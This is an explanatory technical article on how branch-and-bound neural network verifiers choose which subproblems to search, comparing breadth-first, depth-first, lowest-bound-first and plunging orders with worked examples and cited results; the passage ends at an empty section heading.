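# How neural network verifiers choose which subproblems to search

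## What does a neural network verifier compute, and where do its subproblems come from?

A neural network verifier is a program that takes a trained network and a specification, which requires every input in a given region to produce an output that meets a given condition. The verifier tries either to prove that the network meets the specification or to find a counterexample, an input in the region for which the network violates it. A proof covers every input in the region, not only those that somebody thought to test. Verifiers are typically applied to image classifiers, which tiny changes to an image can fool, and to networks that steer vehicles or robots.

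Most verifiers that can in principle settle every such question use branch and bound. When they cannot settle a problem directly, they split it into subproblems, split those again if necessary, and stop once they have proved every subproblem or found a counterexample in one of them. A hard problem can produce tens of thousands of subproblems, and the verifier has to process them in some order.

### From robustness to a minimum

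The standard example of a specification is local robustness. An image classifier computes a score for each label and outputs the label with the highest score. Given an image x₀ that the network labels correctly, local robustness requires the label to stay the same for every image x whose pixels each differ from those in x₀ by at most a small amount ε. In the notation of *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025), the allowed inputs satisfy ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε, and the score of the original label minus the highest competing score must be positive.

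That difference is a safety margin, and it reduces the classifier's many outputs to one number. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) shows how to do the same for any Boolean combination of linear inequalities on the outputs, by adding a few layers to the end of the network. The result is a network f with a single output and the specification f(x) > 0. If the minimum of f over the allowed region is positive, the specification holds. Otherwise, any input that attains the minimum is a counterexample.

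Finding this minimum would be easy if f were linear, but its activation function is not. That function is usually the ReLU, max(0, z), which returns z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Once the sign of every ReLU's input is fixed, the network is a single affine function, which linear programming handles quickly. But a network with N ReLUs has up to 2^N sign patterns (*Learning to Split*, 2025). Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every instance. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired flaws in the original proof and showed that the problem is NP-hard even with a single hidden layer and a single output. The difficulty comes from the number of sign patterns, since Sälzer and Lange's argument gives a polynomial-time algorithm when the number of ReLUs is bounded.

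### Relaxations and the lower bound

Verifiers therefore start with a lower bound on the true minimum, which is easier to compute. They replace the network with a relaxation, a simpler over-approximation that includes all of the network's behaviours and some it does not have. The lower bound, written p̂, is the smallest margin in the relaxation. The true minimum cannot be below p̂ because the relaxation includes everything the network can do.

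To build a relaxation, a verifier first finds, for each ReLU, an interval [l, u] that is certain to contain the ReLU's input z. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU outputs z, and if u ≤ 0, it outputs 0. In both cases the ReLU is linear over the interval and is called stable. If l < 0 < u, the ReLU is unstable, and the relaxation replaces its kinked graph with a triangle. The output must be at least 0, at least z, and at most u(z − l)/(u − l), the line joining the ReLU's values at the two ends of the interval.

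*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compares two ways of turning these lines into p̂. The first gives all of them to a linear programming solver. The second, bound propagation, keeps a single lower line αz for each unstable ReLU, with any slope α between 0 and 1, and substitutes the lines backwards through the layers until a linear function of the input bounds the output from below. A linear function can be minimised over a box without a solver, by setting each coordinate to its lower end if its coefficient is positive and to its upper end if it is negative. Wang and colleagues say bound propagation is a few orders of magnitude faster, partly because it runs well on GPUs.

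A positive p̂ proves the specification. If p̂ is negative, the verifier runs the real network on x̂, the input at which the relaxation reaches its minimum. This check takes very little compute. If the real output also violates the specification, x̂ is a real counterexample and the verifier stops. Otherwise, x̂ is a spurious counterexample, an artefact of the approximation, and the instance (one network together with one specification) is still undecided.

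### A network with two neurons

All of this fits into an example small enough to check by hand. Let

f(x) = 0.6 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 0.5), for x in [−1, 1],

with the specification f(x) > 0. Write A for ReLU(x) and B for ReLU(x + 0.5). The graph of f is flat at 0.6 up to x = −0.5, falls in a straight line to 0.1 at x = 0, and stays at 0.1 from there on. So the specification holds, with a margin of 0.1.

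A verifier has only the intervals to go on. The input of A lies in [−1, 1] and the input of B in [−0.5, 1.5], so both neurons are unstable. B enters f with a minus sign, which means that a lower bound on f needs an upper bound on B. With l = −0.5 and u = 1.5 the upper line is 0.75(x + 1). A enters with a plus sign, so the lower lines A ≥ 0 and A ≥ x apply. Together they give

f(x) ≥ 0.6 + max(0, x) − 0.75(x + 1).

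The right-hand side is smallest at x = 0, so p̂ = 0.6 − 0.75 = −0.15. The real network gives f(0) = 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, so the counterexample is spurious. The whole error of 0.25 comes from B, whose true value at x = 0 is 0.5, while its upper line gives 0.75.

We now split B into its two cases. Where x + 0.5 ≥ 0, B equals x + 0.5, so f(x) = 0.1 + A − x, which is at least 0.1 because A ≥ x. Where x + 0.5 < 0, B is 0, so f(x) = 0.6 + A, which is at least 0.6. Both lower bounds are positive and the cases cover all of [−1, 1], so this proves the specification without splitting A.

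Changing the constant from 0.6 produces the other outcomes, neither of which needs a split. With 0.8, p̂ is 0.05, so the first bound proves the property. With 0.4, p̂ is −0.35, again at x = 0. The real network gives f(0) = −0.1, so x = 0 is a real counterexample.

### The branch-and-bound loop

For larger networks one split is rarely enough, and the verifier repeats the procedure:

1. Put the original problem on a list of open subproblems.
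2. If the list is empty, stop: the specification is proved.
3. Take a subproblem off the list and compute its lower bound p̂ and the minimising input x̂.
4. If p̂ is positive, discard the subproblem as proved and go back to step 2.
5. Otherwise run the real network on x̂. If the output breaks the specification, stop: x̂ is a counterexample.
6. If x̂ is spurious, split the subproblem in two, put both parts on the list and go back to step 2.

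A time limit can interrupt the loop at any point, leaving the verifier without a verdict. Many implementations take a batch of subproblems off the list at once to keep a GPU busy. Bunel and colleagues compute a new subproblem's bound as soon as a split creates it, while the version in Zhang and colleagues computes it only when the subproblem comes off the list. This difference matters if the verifier ranks subproblems by their bounds, because it then needs the bounds before choosing which one to take off the list.

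The loop also runs only on problems that faster methods leave unsolved. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the field's 2025 competition, typically begins with an adversarial attack, a fast gradient-based search for counterexamples. Failing to find one doesn't prove that none exist, so the verifier then makes one bounding pass over the whole region. It starts to branch only if both steps are inconclusive, according to the tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026).

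The splits form a binary tree. Its root is the original problem, and every other node is the original problem plus the constraints from the splits on the path to it. The depth of a node is the number of splits between it and the root. The open subproblems are the nodes that the verifier has created but not yet proved or split.

*Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example tree for a network with two inputs. The root has p̂ = −2.7 and a spurious counterexample. Its two children, at depth 1, have bounds of −2.52 and −2.65, and their counterexamples are also spurious. At depth 2 the bounds are 0.23, 0.24, −0.75 and −2. The positive bounds prove two of these subproblems, the one with −0.75 would need another split, and the one with −2 yields a real counterexample. The search then ends with the −0.75 subproblem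 still open, because a single violation refutes the specification.

### Splitting ReLUs and splitting inputs

The split of B in the worked example was a ReLU split, which divides a problem in two according to whether an unstable neuron's input is non-negative or negative. That neuron no longer needs a relaxation in either subproblem. The added constraint often fixes the signs of other neurons' inputs too. In the example, x + 0.5 < 0 also forces the input of A below zero. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes how verifiers use bounds on the neurons to detect these forced signs and to discard combinations of signs that no network input can produce.

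An input split cuts the allowed region instead, usually by halving the range of one input dimension. The smaller input box narrows the interval [l, u] of neurons in every layer, which tightens the relaxation throughout the network and makes some unstable ReLUs stable. Bunel and colleagues list this tightening among the main advantages of input splits. They also list simplicity, since half a box is never empty, whereas ReLU constraints can contradict each other.

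Splitting the input range [−1, 1] at zero works just as well in the worked example. On [0, 1], both neurons are active and f is exactly 0.1. On [−1, 0], A is 0 and the input of B lies in [−0.5, 0.5], so B's upper line is 0.5(x + 1) and the bound is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. But this network has only one input, while a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard set of small test images, has 784 pixels. Halving every pixel's range once would produce 2^784 boxes.

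Bunel and colleagues found input splitting highly effective on small problems with few inputs but often inadequate on large networks. Some methods for choosing the best input dimension to split require much more computation as the number of inputs grows, and in a large network the input dimensions are a small share of the places where a verifier could split. The tool PyRAT splits inputs on smaller problems and ReLUs on larger networks, according to a description reproduced in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Li and colleagues recommend input splitting for controllers, whose inputs are often a few state variables such as position and speed.

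The boundary between splitting inputs and splitting neurons is not strict. CORA, another entrant in that competition, splits both together. For a controller coupled to the physical system it steers, *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) splits the controller's neurons and the range of the system's state. *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) cuts the input region along arbitrary hyperplanes, so a single cut can involve several input dimensions.

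### Where the computation goes

The loop leaves three things unspecified, which Bunel and colleagues explicitly separate. The search order determines which open subproblem to process next, the splitting rule determines which neuron or input dimension to split in it, and the bounding method determines how tight p̂ is and how much computation it requires. Zhang and colleagues propose a new search order and note that it works with any existing splitting rule.

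Their effects on running time still interact. Suppose the verifier splits A instead of B in the worked example. If it then recomputes the interval for B's input in each subproblem, both bounds come out at 0.1 and the proof is complete. If it saves time by keeping the old interval [−0.5, 1.5], both bounds stay at −0.15. Splitting B works even with the old intervals, so whether A was a bad choice depends on the bounding method. Bunel and colleagues describe the same trade-off for real networks, where recomputing every interval after every split can take more time than it saves, and recomputing the intervals for only some layers is sometimes enough.

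A verifier can also tighten its bounds by optimizing the slopes used in bound propagation. With a single lower line αx for A, the bound on the unsplit example is the minimum of −0.15 + (α − 0.75)x over [−1, 1]. That is −0.9 for α = 0, −0.4 for α = 1 and −0.15 for α = 0.75, so a few steps of gradient ascent on α can match the bound from the triangle relaxation. Getting a tighter bound than the triangle's requires constraints that each involve several neurons, and these take more computation. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, add such constraints for only a few selected neurons. On fully connected MNIST networks, their version of the verifier Marabou solved 49% more queries than the original, with 17% less running time.

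Changing how long a bound takes to compute can matter far more than that. Wang and colleagues replaced the linear programming solver inside branch and bound with their own form of bound propagation and report verification up to three orders of magnitude faster. Differences this large could easily hide the effect of search order, so an experiment on search order is informative only if the programs it compares use the same bounds and splitting rule.

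### Soundness and completeness

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) defines a verifier as sound if every proof it returns is valid and every counterexample it returns is genuine. It defines a verifier as complete if, for any network, it returns a proof or a counterexample in finite time. Zhang and colleagues instead use "completeness" for the correctness of a "violated" verdict and treat termination separately.

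Branch and bound is sound because the relaxation contains every real behaviour, the two parts of a split cover the whole, and step 5 tests each candidate on the real network. The order of the subproblems doesn't affect soundness. In the competition that Kaulen and colleagues describe, a tool earns 10 points for a correct verdict and loses 150 for a wrong one. When tools disagree, the organisers accept a claimed violation only if the tool supplies an input and the network violates the specification when they run it on that input.

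A single bounding pass is sound but incomplete, as the −0.15 in the example shows. Splitting ReLUs makes the verifier complete. A path down the tree can split each ReLU only once, so after at most N splits the network is linear within the subproblem. The relaxation is then exact, and a negative minimum corresponds to a real counterexample.

That argument depends on a bounding method that takes the split constraints into account, and Wang and colleagues point out that earlier forms of bound propagation did not. In the worked example, suppose the verifier splits A, then B, and reaches the subproblem with x ≥ 0 and x + 0.5 < 0, which no input satisfies. A method that substitutes x for A and 0 for B but ignores the constraints will minimise 0.6 + x over all of [−1, 1] and report −0.4 at x = −1. The real value there is 0.6, so the counterexample is spurious, but the verifier is stuck because there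 is no ReLU left to split. To fix this, Wang and colleagues give each split constraint a non-negative multiplier β and tune the multipliers by gradient ascent. Here a multiplier of 1 on x ≥ 0 subtracts x from the expression, which raises the bound to 0.6 and closes the subproblem.

Input splitting has no such limit on depth, since a range can be halved forever. Boetius and colleagues nevertheless list a complete combination, which halves the input ranges, bounds the outputs by interval arithmetic (pushing ranges through the network), and processes the subproblems in the order they were created. The one difficult case is a true minimum of exactly zero. If we replace 0.6 with 0.5 in the example and require only that f(x) ≥ 0, the property is true. But on any box of width h to the right of zero, interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −h, which stays negative however small the box is.

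In practice, the time limit usually matters more than a complete verifier's guarantee of eventually reaching an answer. The competition caps the combined time limits of a benchmark at six hours, which leaves an average of 3.6 minutes per instance if there are 100 instances. A complete verifier that must check even a modest fraction of the 2^N sign patterns times out and scores zero on that instance.

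## When does the order of the subproblems change the time to a verdict?

Search order can greatly change how long branch-and-bound takes to find a counterexample, but it has almost no effect on how long a proof takes.

### If the specification holds

Suppose the specification holds, and the bound and the splitting rule depend only on the subproblem itself. No subproblem contains a counterexample, so the verifier has to remove every subproblem it puts on the list before the run can end.

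Every order starts with the same root. The root's bound determines whether the verifier splits it, and the splitting rule determines its two children, so the decision and the children are the same in every order. The same is true for each child, and so on down the tree. All orders therefore build the same tree and compute the same bounds, but in different sequences.

In *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025) conclude that the order of the branches doesn't affect the overall running time of standard branch and bound, since the branches share no information. They mention only a slight preference for depth-first search, which follows one branch down before it returns to the others, because it accesses memory more efficiently. Their conclusion is right for proofs, and the algorithm in their paper returns only "proved"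 or "unknown". It is too strong as a statement about all runs, because it ignores those that find a counterexample.

Zhang and colleagues use the same argument to defend their search order, which looks for counterexamples first. They say that if there are none, the verifier visits the same subproblems in a different order, so it won't be much slower. This also implies that it won't be much faster, so a large speedup on certified instances needs another explanation.

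The order of the subproblems can somewhat change the running time even when the number of bound computations stays the same. A GPU works best on large batches, and some orders keep more subproblems open at once than others. Order can also matter when several workers run in parallel. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier that can divide a problem into subproblems and put them in a queue shared by several workers. The run ends as soon as one worker finds a counterexample, but a proof has to wait for the last worker to finish. If the hardest subproblem is at the back of the queue, the other workers sit idle while one of them solves it.

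### If the specification fails

If a verifier splits every subproblem above depth 10 in two and settles every subproblem at depth 10, the search tree has 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,047 subproblems, of which 1,024 are leaves. Certifying this tree takes 2,047 bound computations in any order.

Suppose that one leaf yields a real counterexample. The ten subproblems above it contain the same input, but their looser relaxations produce only spurious counterexamples, so the verifier has to reach the leaf to detect the violation. If it computes the bounds of both children at every split and always continues with the child that contains this input, it needs 1 + 2 × 10 = 21 bound computations. A verifier that computes a bound only when it takes a subproblem off the list needs 11. If the verifier chooses the wrong child first at every split, it needs all 2,047.

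Wrong choices near the root add the most time. A depth-first search that enters the wrong half after the first split computes 1,022 unnecessary bounds before it backtracks, compared with two if it makes the same mistake after the ninth split. The relaxations are also loosest near the root, so the bounds there are the least reliable guide to which half to search first.

The gap is wider in larger trees. On one small network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images, Zhou and colleagues' baseline visited an average of 63,810 subproblems on the hard instances it proved. A complete tree of about that size has depth 15, and a verifier could reach any one of its leaves with 31 bound computations. In a very small tree, a better order saves little. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, taking subproblems in the order they were created requires seven visits to find the violation. Opening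 the child with a bound of −2 before its sibling with −1.8 saves two visits.

The benefit of a good order also depends on the number of violating leaves, and is greatest when violations are rare. Suppose a search reaches the 1,024 leaves in random order and has time for a tenth of them. Its chance of finding a violation is 10% if there is one violating leaf, and about 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, if there are ten.

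### Time limits and the chance of finding a violation

If the tree is finite and there is no time limit, the order can't change the verdict, because every order eventually either reaches a real counterexample or works through the whole tree. Input splits can make the tree infinite, as in the earlier case of a minimum of exactly zero. A depth-first search that enters a part of the input region where this happens would never reach a violation elsewhere, while a search that takes subproblems in the order they were created eventually would.

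With a time limit, the verdict can also be "unknown". If the specification holds, the verifier has to search the whole tree, and the order doesn't affect whether it finishes in time. If the specification fails, the order may determine whether the verdict is "violated" or "unknown". So under the two conditions above, a better search order can increase the number of instances that a tool falsifies, but not the number that it certifies.

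This suggests that the chance of finding a violation within a given budget, when one exists, is a more useful measure than average running time. The budget can be a number of bound computations or a number of seconds, and seconds have the advantage of including the time spent choosing subproblems. For a single instance and a deterministic search order, the chance is either 0 or 1. An experiment therefore has to estimate it as the share of many falsifiable instances in which the search finds a violation within the budget or, if the order is random, over repeated runs with different seeds.

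The effect of search order is hard to measure because nobody knows exactly which instances are falsifiable. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023) assembled 683 instances from five benchmarks in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*. Of these, 453 are known to satisfy their specification and 136 to violate it, while no tool had settled the other 94. Counting only the 136 would leave out any violations that every tool missed, which are probably the hardest to find. Averaging the running time over all instances would hide much of the effect of search order, because the certified instances outnumber the falsified ones by more than three to one.

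How much an "unknown" matters depends on the application. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* includes a procedure that looks for a small set of input features sufficient to determine a network's prediction. The procedure treats a timeout as if the verifier had found a violation, so a missed violation takes extra time but doesn't change the result. Someone repairing a network, however, needs the actual counterexample.

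### When one branch can help another

The argument for certified instances still holds when information passes down a branch, since the path is part of the subproblem. For example, the method in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tries out a split before committing to it. If some other neuron is active in both halves, it must be active in the whole subproblem. The verifier can use this fact in all the descendants, and the tree is still the same whatever order it searches in.

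Information that passes between branches is different, because a subproblem's bound then depends on what the verifier has already proved elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues' method, BICCOS, does this with cutting planes, which are extra linear constraints that tighten a relaxation. Let zᵢ be 1 if neuron i is active and 0 if it is inactive, with values in between allowed in the relaxation. Suppose the verifier has proved the subproblem in which neurons 1 and 3 are both inactive. No counterexample can have z₁ = z₃ = 0, so the verifier may add the cut

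z₁ + z₃ ≥ 1

to every other subproblem. This excludes some inputs that the network can really receive, but only inputs that the verifier has already proved safe. In general, if the proved subproblem has the neurons in a set P active and those in a set N inactive, the cut is

Σ_{i∈P} zᵢ − Σ_{i∈N} zᵢ ≤ |P| − 1.

In this form, the cut is useless within its own tree. Every other open subproblem has the opposite sign from the proved one at some split, and that sign alone satisfies the cut. In the example, every subproblem on the other side of the first split has z₁ = 1, so z₁ + z₃ ≥ 1 already holds there.

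BICCOS therefore tries to shorten its cuts. It drops the splits that contributed least to the proof and computes the bound again. If the bound is still positive, the remaining splits give a stronger cut. If neuron 3 alone is enough in the example, the cut becomes z₃ = 1, which can tighten the relaxation in the half of the tree where neuron 1 is active. A cut with k neurons rules out one in 2ᵏ of all sign patterns, so shortening a cut from ten neurons to two raises the share it rules out from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 4.

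Search order now matters even for a proof. Subproblems near the root have few splits and therefore yield short cuts, so Zhou and colleagues process the shallowest subproblems first (breadth-first search). In their experiments, BICCOS shortened cuts only during the first 40 iterations, so the order also determined which subproblems' proofs could produce shortened cuts.

Before the main search, BICCOS can also grow several shallow trees with different splits, since a cut from one tree may be useful in another even without shortening. In that phase it prioritizes the subproblems with the *highest* lower bounds, which are closest to being proved, whereas a search for violations would normally prioritize those with the lowest.

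The table compares the basic version of BICCOS, without the extra trees, with the same verifier without cuts. Both use the same splitting rule.

| Benchmark | Proved, no cuts | Proved, BICCOS | Subproblems, no cuts | Subproblems, BICCOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 71.0% | 76.5% | 3,145 | 3,331 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 45.5% | 47.5% | 63,810 | 18,614 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 47.5% | 52.0% | 18,106 | 9,804 |
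| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix-4 | 51.0% | 55.0% | 1,566 | 26,609 |
| CIFAR-100 (2024) | 59.5% | 62.5% | 1,886 | 1,465 |
| TinyImageNet (2024) | 67.5% | 70.0% | 907 | 903 |

BICCOS proved more instances on all six benchmarks, usually with fewer subproblems per hard instance. On CNN-A-Mix-4, however, it used about 17 times as many. Zhou and colleagues suggest that cuts may help less on such a model. The additional instances BICCOS proved there may also have contributed. If each method's average covers the instances it proved, a few very hard ones could raise BICCOS's average a lot.

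These results are good evidence that sharing information between branches helps. They are much weaker evidence for breadth-first search, because none of the experiments runs BICCOS with the same cuts in a depth-first order. The case for breadth-first search still rests only on the argument that shallow proofs make better cuts. That argument seems plausible to me, but the size of the effect is unknown.

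### Clause learning and restarts

Solvers for logical formulas have for decades shared information between branches by learning clauses. Duong and colleagues built a verifier, NeuralSAT, that does the same. It gives each ReLU a Boolean variable that is true when the neuron is active. When it finds that no counterexample can have a certain combination of active and inactive neurons, it identifies which of its earlier decisions are responsible and adds a clause that forbids that combination of decisions.

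In one example, NeuralSAT makes v₅ false at its third decision and v₁ true at its sixth. Existing clauses then force the signs of three more neurons, and another clause forbids that combination. NeuralSAT learns a clause that rules out v₁ being true while v₅ is false, returns directly to the third decision and makes v₁ false. Without this clause, a search could reach the same conflict again after changing its fourth or fifth decision, even though neither contributed to the conflict.

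Duong and colleagues point out that in their largest network, which has 62,464 neurons, the average clause has 16 literals and so blocks 2^62,448 sign patterns. That is only 1 in 65,536 of all the patterns, and many of the blocked patterns were already impossible because the neurons' bounds or the other signs rule them out.

NeuralSAT also restarts after 300 branches or 50 seconds. It discards its decisions, keeps the learned clauses and begins again with a different sequence of splits. Zhou and colleagues' observation about cuts helps explain why this could work. A clause that lists every split on a path has no effect elsewhere in the same tree, but it may well have an effect in a new one.

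On 60 hard instances, with at most three restarts and a limit of 1,800 seconds, the version with restarts proved 20 more than the version without, an increase of 53%. The specification holds in all 60, so no search order could have produced this gain in a verifier that meets the two conditions. But the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the learned clauses from that of the new splits, which may happen to give a much smaller tree. Duong and colleagues expect restarts without learned clauses to help little, since they would amount to rerunning the verifier with another random seed, but they didn't test this.

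Learned conflicts can also carry over from one verification problem to the next. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* uses this to find the largest ε for which an image's label is stable, which takes a series of runs with different values of ε. A combination of signs that the verifier has ruled out for a large region is also impossible in any smaller region inside it, so conflicts can pass only from larger values of ε to smaller ones. The order of the runs therefore matters. For 1,000 MNIST images, reusing conflicts reduced the average time from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds and increased the number of images solved within the time limit from 160 to 185. The verifier recorded about 107 conflicts per image, but inherited conflicts closed a subproblem or forced a sign only about eight times.

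Isac and colleagues shorten the clauses by examining the proofs. Their verifier proves a subproblem by finding a contradictory weighted sum of linear constraints. It then traces which splits those constraints depend on and includes only those in the clause. Such a clause can be useful immediately, without a restart or a new problem.

### Splitting rules that depend on earlier subproblems

The argument can also fail because of the splitting rule, even if the branches share no cuts or clauses. BaBSR, a common rule from Bunel and colleagues, scores each neuron from the bounds and weights in the current subproblem, so it makes the same choice whenever it meets that subproblem. Other rules use information that builds up during the run. Isac and colleagues combine Marabou's own rule with VSIDS, a rule from logic solvers that favours variables involved in recent conflicts. Processing the subproblems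 in another order changes which conflicts are recent, so the verifier may split the same subproblem on a different neuron.

Marabou's pseudo-impact rule estimates, during the search, how much each ReLU affects the total violation of the ReLU constraints. Davis and colleagues call this rule dynamic, in contrast to BaBSR. Reluplex, an older verifier, repairs violated ReLU constraints one at a time and splits a ReLU after repairing it too many times. If estimates or repair counts like these carry over from one branch to another, the search tree depends on the order of the subproblems even when the specification holds.

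This is easy to check experimentally. If a verifier meets the two conditions and certifies an instance under two search orders, it will process exactly the same number of subproblems under both. If the numbers differ, the verifier has built different trees, and the comparison no longer measures the effect of search order alone.

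## What do first-in-first-out, depth-first and lowest-bound-first orders cost?

A verifier can take open subproblems in the order it created them, follow one branch to the bottom before returning to the others, or always take the subproblem with the smallest lower bound. The three orders use the same branch-and-bound loop and differ only in the data structure that holds the open subproblems.

### Queue, stack and priority queue

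In first-in-first-out search, the verifier adds new subproblems to the back of a queue and takes the next one from the front. Let L and R be the two halves of the root, LL and LR the halves of L, and so on. If the verifier can't prove any of these subproblems, it visits the root, then L and R, then LL, LR, RL and RR, and then the eight subproblems at depth 3. This is breadth-first search, because the verifier finishes each depth before it starts the next.

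Depth-first search keeps open subproblems on a stack and always takes the newest. After the root, the verifier visits L, LL, LLL and so on down to a leaf. Proving a subproblem adds nothing to the stack, so the verifier then takes the deepest one still open. Whether it visits L or R first depends on the order in which the code adds them, which may be arbitrary.

Lowest-bound-first search uses a priority queue, which always returns the subproblem with the smallest bound p̂. Suppose L has a bound of −1.0 and R a bound of −0.9. The verifier splits L into halves with bounds of −0.8 and −0.7. R now has the lowest bound, so the verifier splits it next instead of continuing below L.

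Even with a million open subproblems, updating the priority queue takes a few dozen comparisons, far less work than computing one bound. A verifier that computes a subproblem's bound only when it takes the subproblem off the queue can rank it by its parent's bound, but then siblings always tie.

### Average cost on a depth-10 tree

The depth-10 tree from the previous section has 1,023 subproblems above 1,024 leaves. We assume that one leaf, chosen at random, yields a real counterexample, and we count one visit each time the verifier takes a subproblem off the list and computes its bound.

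Breadth-first search visits all 1,023 upper subproblems before it reaches any leaf. It then needs to visit between 1 and 1,024 leaves, or 512.5 on average, so the average total is about 1,536 visits.

Depth-first search visits the 11 subproblems on the path from the root to the violating leaf. The other 2,036 lie in subtrees that branch off this path. At each split on the path, the search has an even chance of entering the wrong half first. If it does, it has to finish that whole subtree before returning to the path. On average it visits half of the 2,036, for a total of 11 + 1,018 = 1,029 visits.

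A limit on the number of visits can make the gap much wider than it is on average. After 1,024 visits, depth-first search has a 50% chance of having found the violation, while breadth-first search has tested only one leaf. After 1,536 visits, the chances are 75% for depth-first search and 50% for breadth-first search.

This assumes that the verifier can detect the violation only at the bottom of the tree. If the relaxation produces a real counterexample in one subproblem at depth 3, breadth-first search finds it within 15 visits. Depth-first search may need 1,793 visits, because it may have to search seven-eighths of the tree first. Neither order is better for every instance, and the choice depends on how many splits the verifier typically needs to detect a violation.

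### Memory

Each split removes one subproblem from the list and adds two. Depth-first search makes at most ten splits on the way to a leaf, so it never has more than 11 open subproblems in this tree. Breadth-first search has 1,024 when it reaches the first leaf. In a tree of depth 20, depth-first search would have at most 21 open subproblems, and breadth-first search would have more than a million. Memory use therefore grows linearly with depth for depth-first search and exponentially for breadth-first search. Proving subproblems early reduces it for both.

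Memory use also depends on what the verifier stores with each subproblem. A list of splits is small, but a verifier may also store every neuron's interval to avoid recomputing them all. One CIFAR-10 network in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022), which introduces the verifier MN-BaB, has 62,464 ReLUs. Storing both ends of each interval as four-byte numbers takes about 0.5 MB per subproblem. At depth 20, the open subproblems would take up about 10 MB with depth-first search and more than 500 GB with breadth-first search.

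Some verifiers limit the length of the list. *Fast and Complete* (2020) describes a verifier that normally uses bound propagation on a GPU, but passes all open subproblems to a linear programming solver once their number reaches a threshold. If the solver closes one, the verifier tries its parent next, and closing the parent removes all of its descendants from the list. In such a verifier, the order can affect even a proof, because it determines which subproblems are open when the list reaches its limit.

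### Why integer programming uses the lowest bound

Integer programming means optimising a linear function when some of the variables must be whole numbers. Verifying a ReLU network is a special case, with one 0-or-1 variable per ReLU. By default, the integer-programming solver from the software company FICO selects the open subproblem with the best bound, meaning the lowest when minimising. The alternatives include selecting the deepest or highest subproblem in the search tree, the earliest or latest created, or a random one.

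Lowest-bound-first search is a good default because, for a fixed tree, no other order processes fewer subproblems, apart from ties. Suppose the smallest value that any solution can reach is 10. To prove that nothing smaller exists, a solver has to process every subproblem whose lower bound is below 10. It can skip a subproblem with a bound of 12 once it has found the solution with value 10. Depth-first search may process that subproblem before it finds the solution. Lowest-bound-first search never processes it, because until the search finishes, some open subproblem contains the optimal solution and has a bound of at most 10.

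A verifier doesn't get this benefit when the specification holds. It only needs to determine whether the minimum is above zero, so, as Bunel and colleagues point out, it can use zero as the threshold from the start, whatever the search order.

If the specification fails, the same reasoning gives a weaker guarantee. Let m be the true minimum margin, which is negative. Until the verifier finds a violation, some open subproblem contains the input with margin m, so its bound is at most m. Lowest-bound-first search therefore never splits a subproblem whose bound is above m. This may save a lot of work when m = −0.5. But if the network only just violates its specification, say with m = −0.001, almost every unproved subproblem has a bound below m, so the guarantee excludes almost none of them.

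Even without a violation, the order matters in two situations. The first is when a user stops a complete verifier early and uses the bound it has reached so far, as Wang and colleagues suggest. This bound is the smallest one among the open subproblems, so the verifier can raise it only by working on the subproblem that has it. A depth-first search can spend its whole time limit in one half of the tree without improving a poor bound in the other half. The second situation is a search for the minimum itself, which α,β-CROWN can do, for example, to choose the sequence of control actions with the lowest total cost. The argument from integer programming applies in full to such a search.

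### Drifting back to shallow subproblems

*Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) notes that a subproblem's lower bound is at least as tight as its parent's. This makes splitting useful, but it also means that bounds rise with depth, so a search that always picks the subproblem with the lowest bound tends to leave a branch just as it gets deep.

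In an extreme case, the root of the depth-10 tree has a bound of −1.1 and every split raises the bound of both halves by 0.1. The bound then depends only on depth, so lowest-bound-first search becomes breadth-first search, with the same average of 1,536 visits and 1,024 open subproblems. Real splits raise bounds unevenly, which keeps the search in a branch for longer. But even if a subproblem at depth 9 with a bound of −0.2 is one split away from a real counterexample, the search processes every subproblem with a bound below −0.2 first.

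One remedy is to rank subproblems by depth as well as by bound, as Zhang and colleagues do. Integer-programming solvers have another, called plunging or diving, which combines lowest-bound-first with depth-first search. In FICO's solver, one setting determines where a dive starts and another which child continues it. A verifier could do the same:

1. Take the open subproblem with the lowest bound and split it.
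2. Continue with the child that has the lower bound, and put the other child in the priority queue.
3. Repeat step 2 until the verifier has proved the current subproblem or found a counterexample.
4. After a proof, go back to step 1.

In the extreme case above, the first dive reaches a leaf after 11 visits. The other half of the tree then has the lowest bound, so the second dive starts there. The next two dives start in the two quarters that are still unexplored. After 39 visits, plunging has tested four leaves, one in each quarter of the tree, while depth-first search has tested 16 leaves, all in the same sixty-fourth of the tree.

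If the violating leaf is equally likely to be anywhere and the bounds carry no information about it, plunging takes about 1,365 visits on average, fewer than breadth-first search but more than depth-first search. It also leaves about 512 subproblems open at its peak. So plunging is worth using in a verifier only if the bounds are a reasonably good guide to where a dive should start, or if violating leaves cluster together, so that sampling many parts of the tree helps.

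### Batches on a GPU

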